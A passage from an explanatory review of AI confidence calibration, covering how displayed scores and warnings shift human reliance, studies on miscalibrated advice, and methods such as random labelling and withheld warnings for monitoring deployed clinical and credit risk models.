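The proof assumes that the loss is continuous in the threshold and never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. It also assumes that the distribution of losses shifts by at most γ for each unit the threshold moves, and that τ is at least γ. Engineers usually don't know γ and have to estimate it from their knowledge of the users. If they set τ too low, they lose the guarantee, and if they set it too high, they need more rounds of labelling. The theory also assumes that users' behaviour depends only on the current threshold, so it doesn't cover users who gradually learn to ignore warnings.

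The experiments used real credit records but simulated reactions. The system approved applicants with a low estimated risk and sent the others to a human reviewer. The simulated applicants could lower their estimated risk by 0.3 if that would get them approved automatically. Half of the people in the data had serious payment problems, and approved applicants with such problems could make up at most 30% of all applicants. Each round used 2,000 applicants, and this limit was meant to hold with 90% probability.

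Li, Chen and colleagues estimated γ to be at most 1.38. The method kept the risk within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, and the final risk also stayed within it for some smaller values of τ. The limit was loose, since approving everybody would have given a risk of 50%. A second experiment used a more realistic rate of payment problems, 6.4%, and limited the average of the worst tenth of losses. It needed 10,000 applicants per round. Neither experiment involved real applicants reacting to a threshold, so the results support the mathematics more than the assumption about behaviour.

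### How people react to the numbers

The strength of these feedback effects depends on how much the displayed score changes people's choices. In the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, participants' rate of adopting the AI's advice was 57% with calibrated scores, 70% with overconfident scores and 40% with underconfident ones, although the AI was equally accurate in every group.

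Telling people about the miscalibration did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, another 126 people learned during ten practice tasks whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and got feedback on the answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the fault, up from less than 30%. But they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, the measured rate of following wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, while the rate of rejecting right advice rose from 73% to 80%. This AI's help raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the explanation. With the calibrated AI, the gain was 12.5 points.

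Other experiments suggest that calibrated scores are not always the best to show. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 150 participants saw a forecast of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 participants decided whether to approve loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases with one of five versions of the predictions.

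Isotonic regression cut the network's ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% on the rain data and from 6.4% to 0.6% on the loans, but it had almost no effect on the correlation between the predictions and people's decisions. A further correction based on prospect theory raised the correlation significantly in both experiments. Prospect theory is a psychological account of choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the corrected system displays 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. People's reported trust did not differ significantly between any of the real predictions.

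Correlation is a weak test of whether calibration helps, because adding 10 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Nizri and colleagues could therefore easily have missed the kind of harm that Li and colleagues found. A higher correlation also does not show that people made better decisions.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, present a more direct conflict because they measured accuracy. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. The researchers used data from 246 people to model how advice changes a person's answer, then searched for the distortion of the confidence scores that would help most. The distortion they found made the advice more confident.

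For each task, 50 people in the United States saw either the original or the more confident advice, chosen at random. The confident version improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, again with 50 people per task, the confident version added 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the two countries combined.

The difference in skill between people and the AI probably explains much of the conflict. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' city task, the advice was right 87% of the time, and people in the earlier group were right 71% of the time before seeing it. If the people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the advice was right in 73% of disagreements. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%. By the same calculation, the AI was right in only 56% of the cases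 where exactly one of them was right. Pushing people to follow advice helps when the adviser is much better than they are, but does little good or even harm when the two are about equal. Over-trust warnings are meant for cases where the user is better than the AI, so overconfident scores would be a particularly bad choice there. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use.

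Underconfident scores may help when the aim is to teach. In the preregistered experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They judged 100 cases with feedback on the right answers, practised with predictions from a network that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without the AI. One group saw the network's original scores, which were underconfident, another saw recalibrated scores, and a third saw only the predicted class.

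Only the group with the cautious scores became better calibrated, with its ECE falling by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups, so people who saw the cautious scores seem mainly to have learned to give less extreme probabilities. The test measured people's judgement after the AI had gone, so this result is compatible with the finding that underconfident scores harm joint decisions. It also shows that an AI's scores can change how confident users are in themselves. The paper cites a 2025 study in which people's self-confidence drifted towards the AI's average confidence. A map that engineers fitted separately for each level of user confidence may therefore go out of date just because people have used the system.

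A warning system could also display one score and use another, calibrated one to decide when to warn, as Pred-RC was designed to do.

### What deployed systems have measured

A brief literature search found no study that measured a network's calibration before and after warnings were introduced. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, one of two studies of hospital models that come close, followed predictions of acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. The models' AUROC did not change significantly between years, but calibration shifted for some predictions. The rate of alerts rose at one hospital and stayed stable at the other. A comparison between years cannot show whether the alerts caused the shifts, because patients and medical practice may have changed too.

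*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes models that triggered alerts in the live record systems of three hospitals. The researchers analyzed calibration at one hospital but had not yet measured the effect on patients' outcomes. The theory shows that warnings can break calibration, but how much they do so in practice remains unknown.

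### How a system could check itself

To find out whether its scores are still calibrated, a clinic has to label some cases that nobody had a reason to check. With the three-level classifier, it could label all 1,000 warned predictions and a random 5% of the 9,000 unwarned ones. If that sample of 450 contains 9 errors, each counts as 20, so the estimate for all 9,000 is 180 errors, with a standard error of about 60. The clinic has to label 50 unwarned cases for each error it finds, compared with fewer than 4 warned ones. It also cannot ethically biopsy healthy-looking skin just to get a label, so it may have to use a second expert's opinion or wait for follow-up results.

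Random labels show how accurate the scores are now, but not what effect the warnings had. To measure that effect, the system has to withhold some warnings at random. In the example of patients returning to hospital, suppose the model gives a group of patients a score of 0.30. If 20% of the warned patients return, compared with 30% of those whose warnings were withheld, the score was right about the risk without help, and the warnings prevented a third of the returns. If 20% of both groups return, the score was too high and the warnings had no effect.

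Withholding 10% of the three-level classifier's 1,000 warnings would leave about 26 errors unflagged. If physicians correct half of the errors they are warned about, about 13 more patients would be misdiagnosed. Withholding warnings is therefore unacceptable for melanoma but may be reasonable for a tool that sorts news articles. Where withholding is unsafe, the system can ask for the user's decision just before it shows the warning, which takes extra time but ensures that every warning is shown.

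*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for finding the best size for the group that goes without score-guided help. A larger group improves the updated score for everyone else but leaves more people without that help. The paper demonstrates the methods on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Randomly withholding warnings within one physician's cases has another weakness. The warnings a physician does get may make them more or less careful with the other cases too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead of cases, so that some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Such a trial needs more patients, because patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes.

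Data from the group without warnings also give engineers a more stable target for refitting. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts what would happen without the system does not change when it is retrained. In the example of alternating scores, the hospital would keep estimating the patients' risk without help at 0.60 and keep helping them.

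Refitting on a schedule then keeps up with gradual changes in cases and users. Each refit needs new labels, and a map based on the last three months of data is always somewhat out of date. Engineers must also choose what to monitor between refits. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compares six procedures in simulations and points out that this choice affects the assumptions engineers must make and how quickly they detect a problem. A refit changes the scores people see, and therefore the cases they hand to the AI, so engineers should label another random sample after each refit, even if the new map fitted the old data perfectly.
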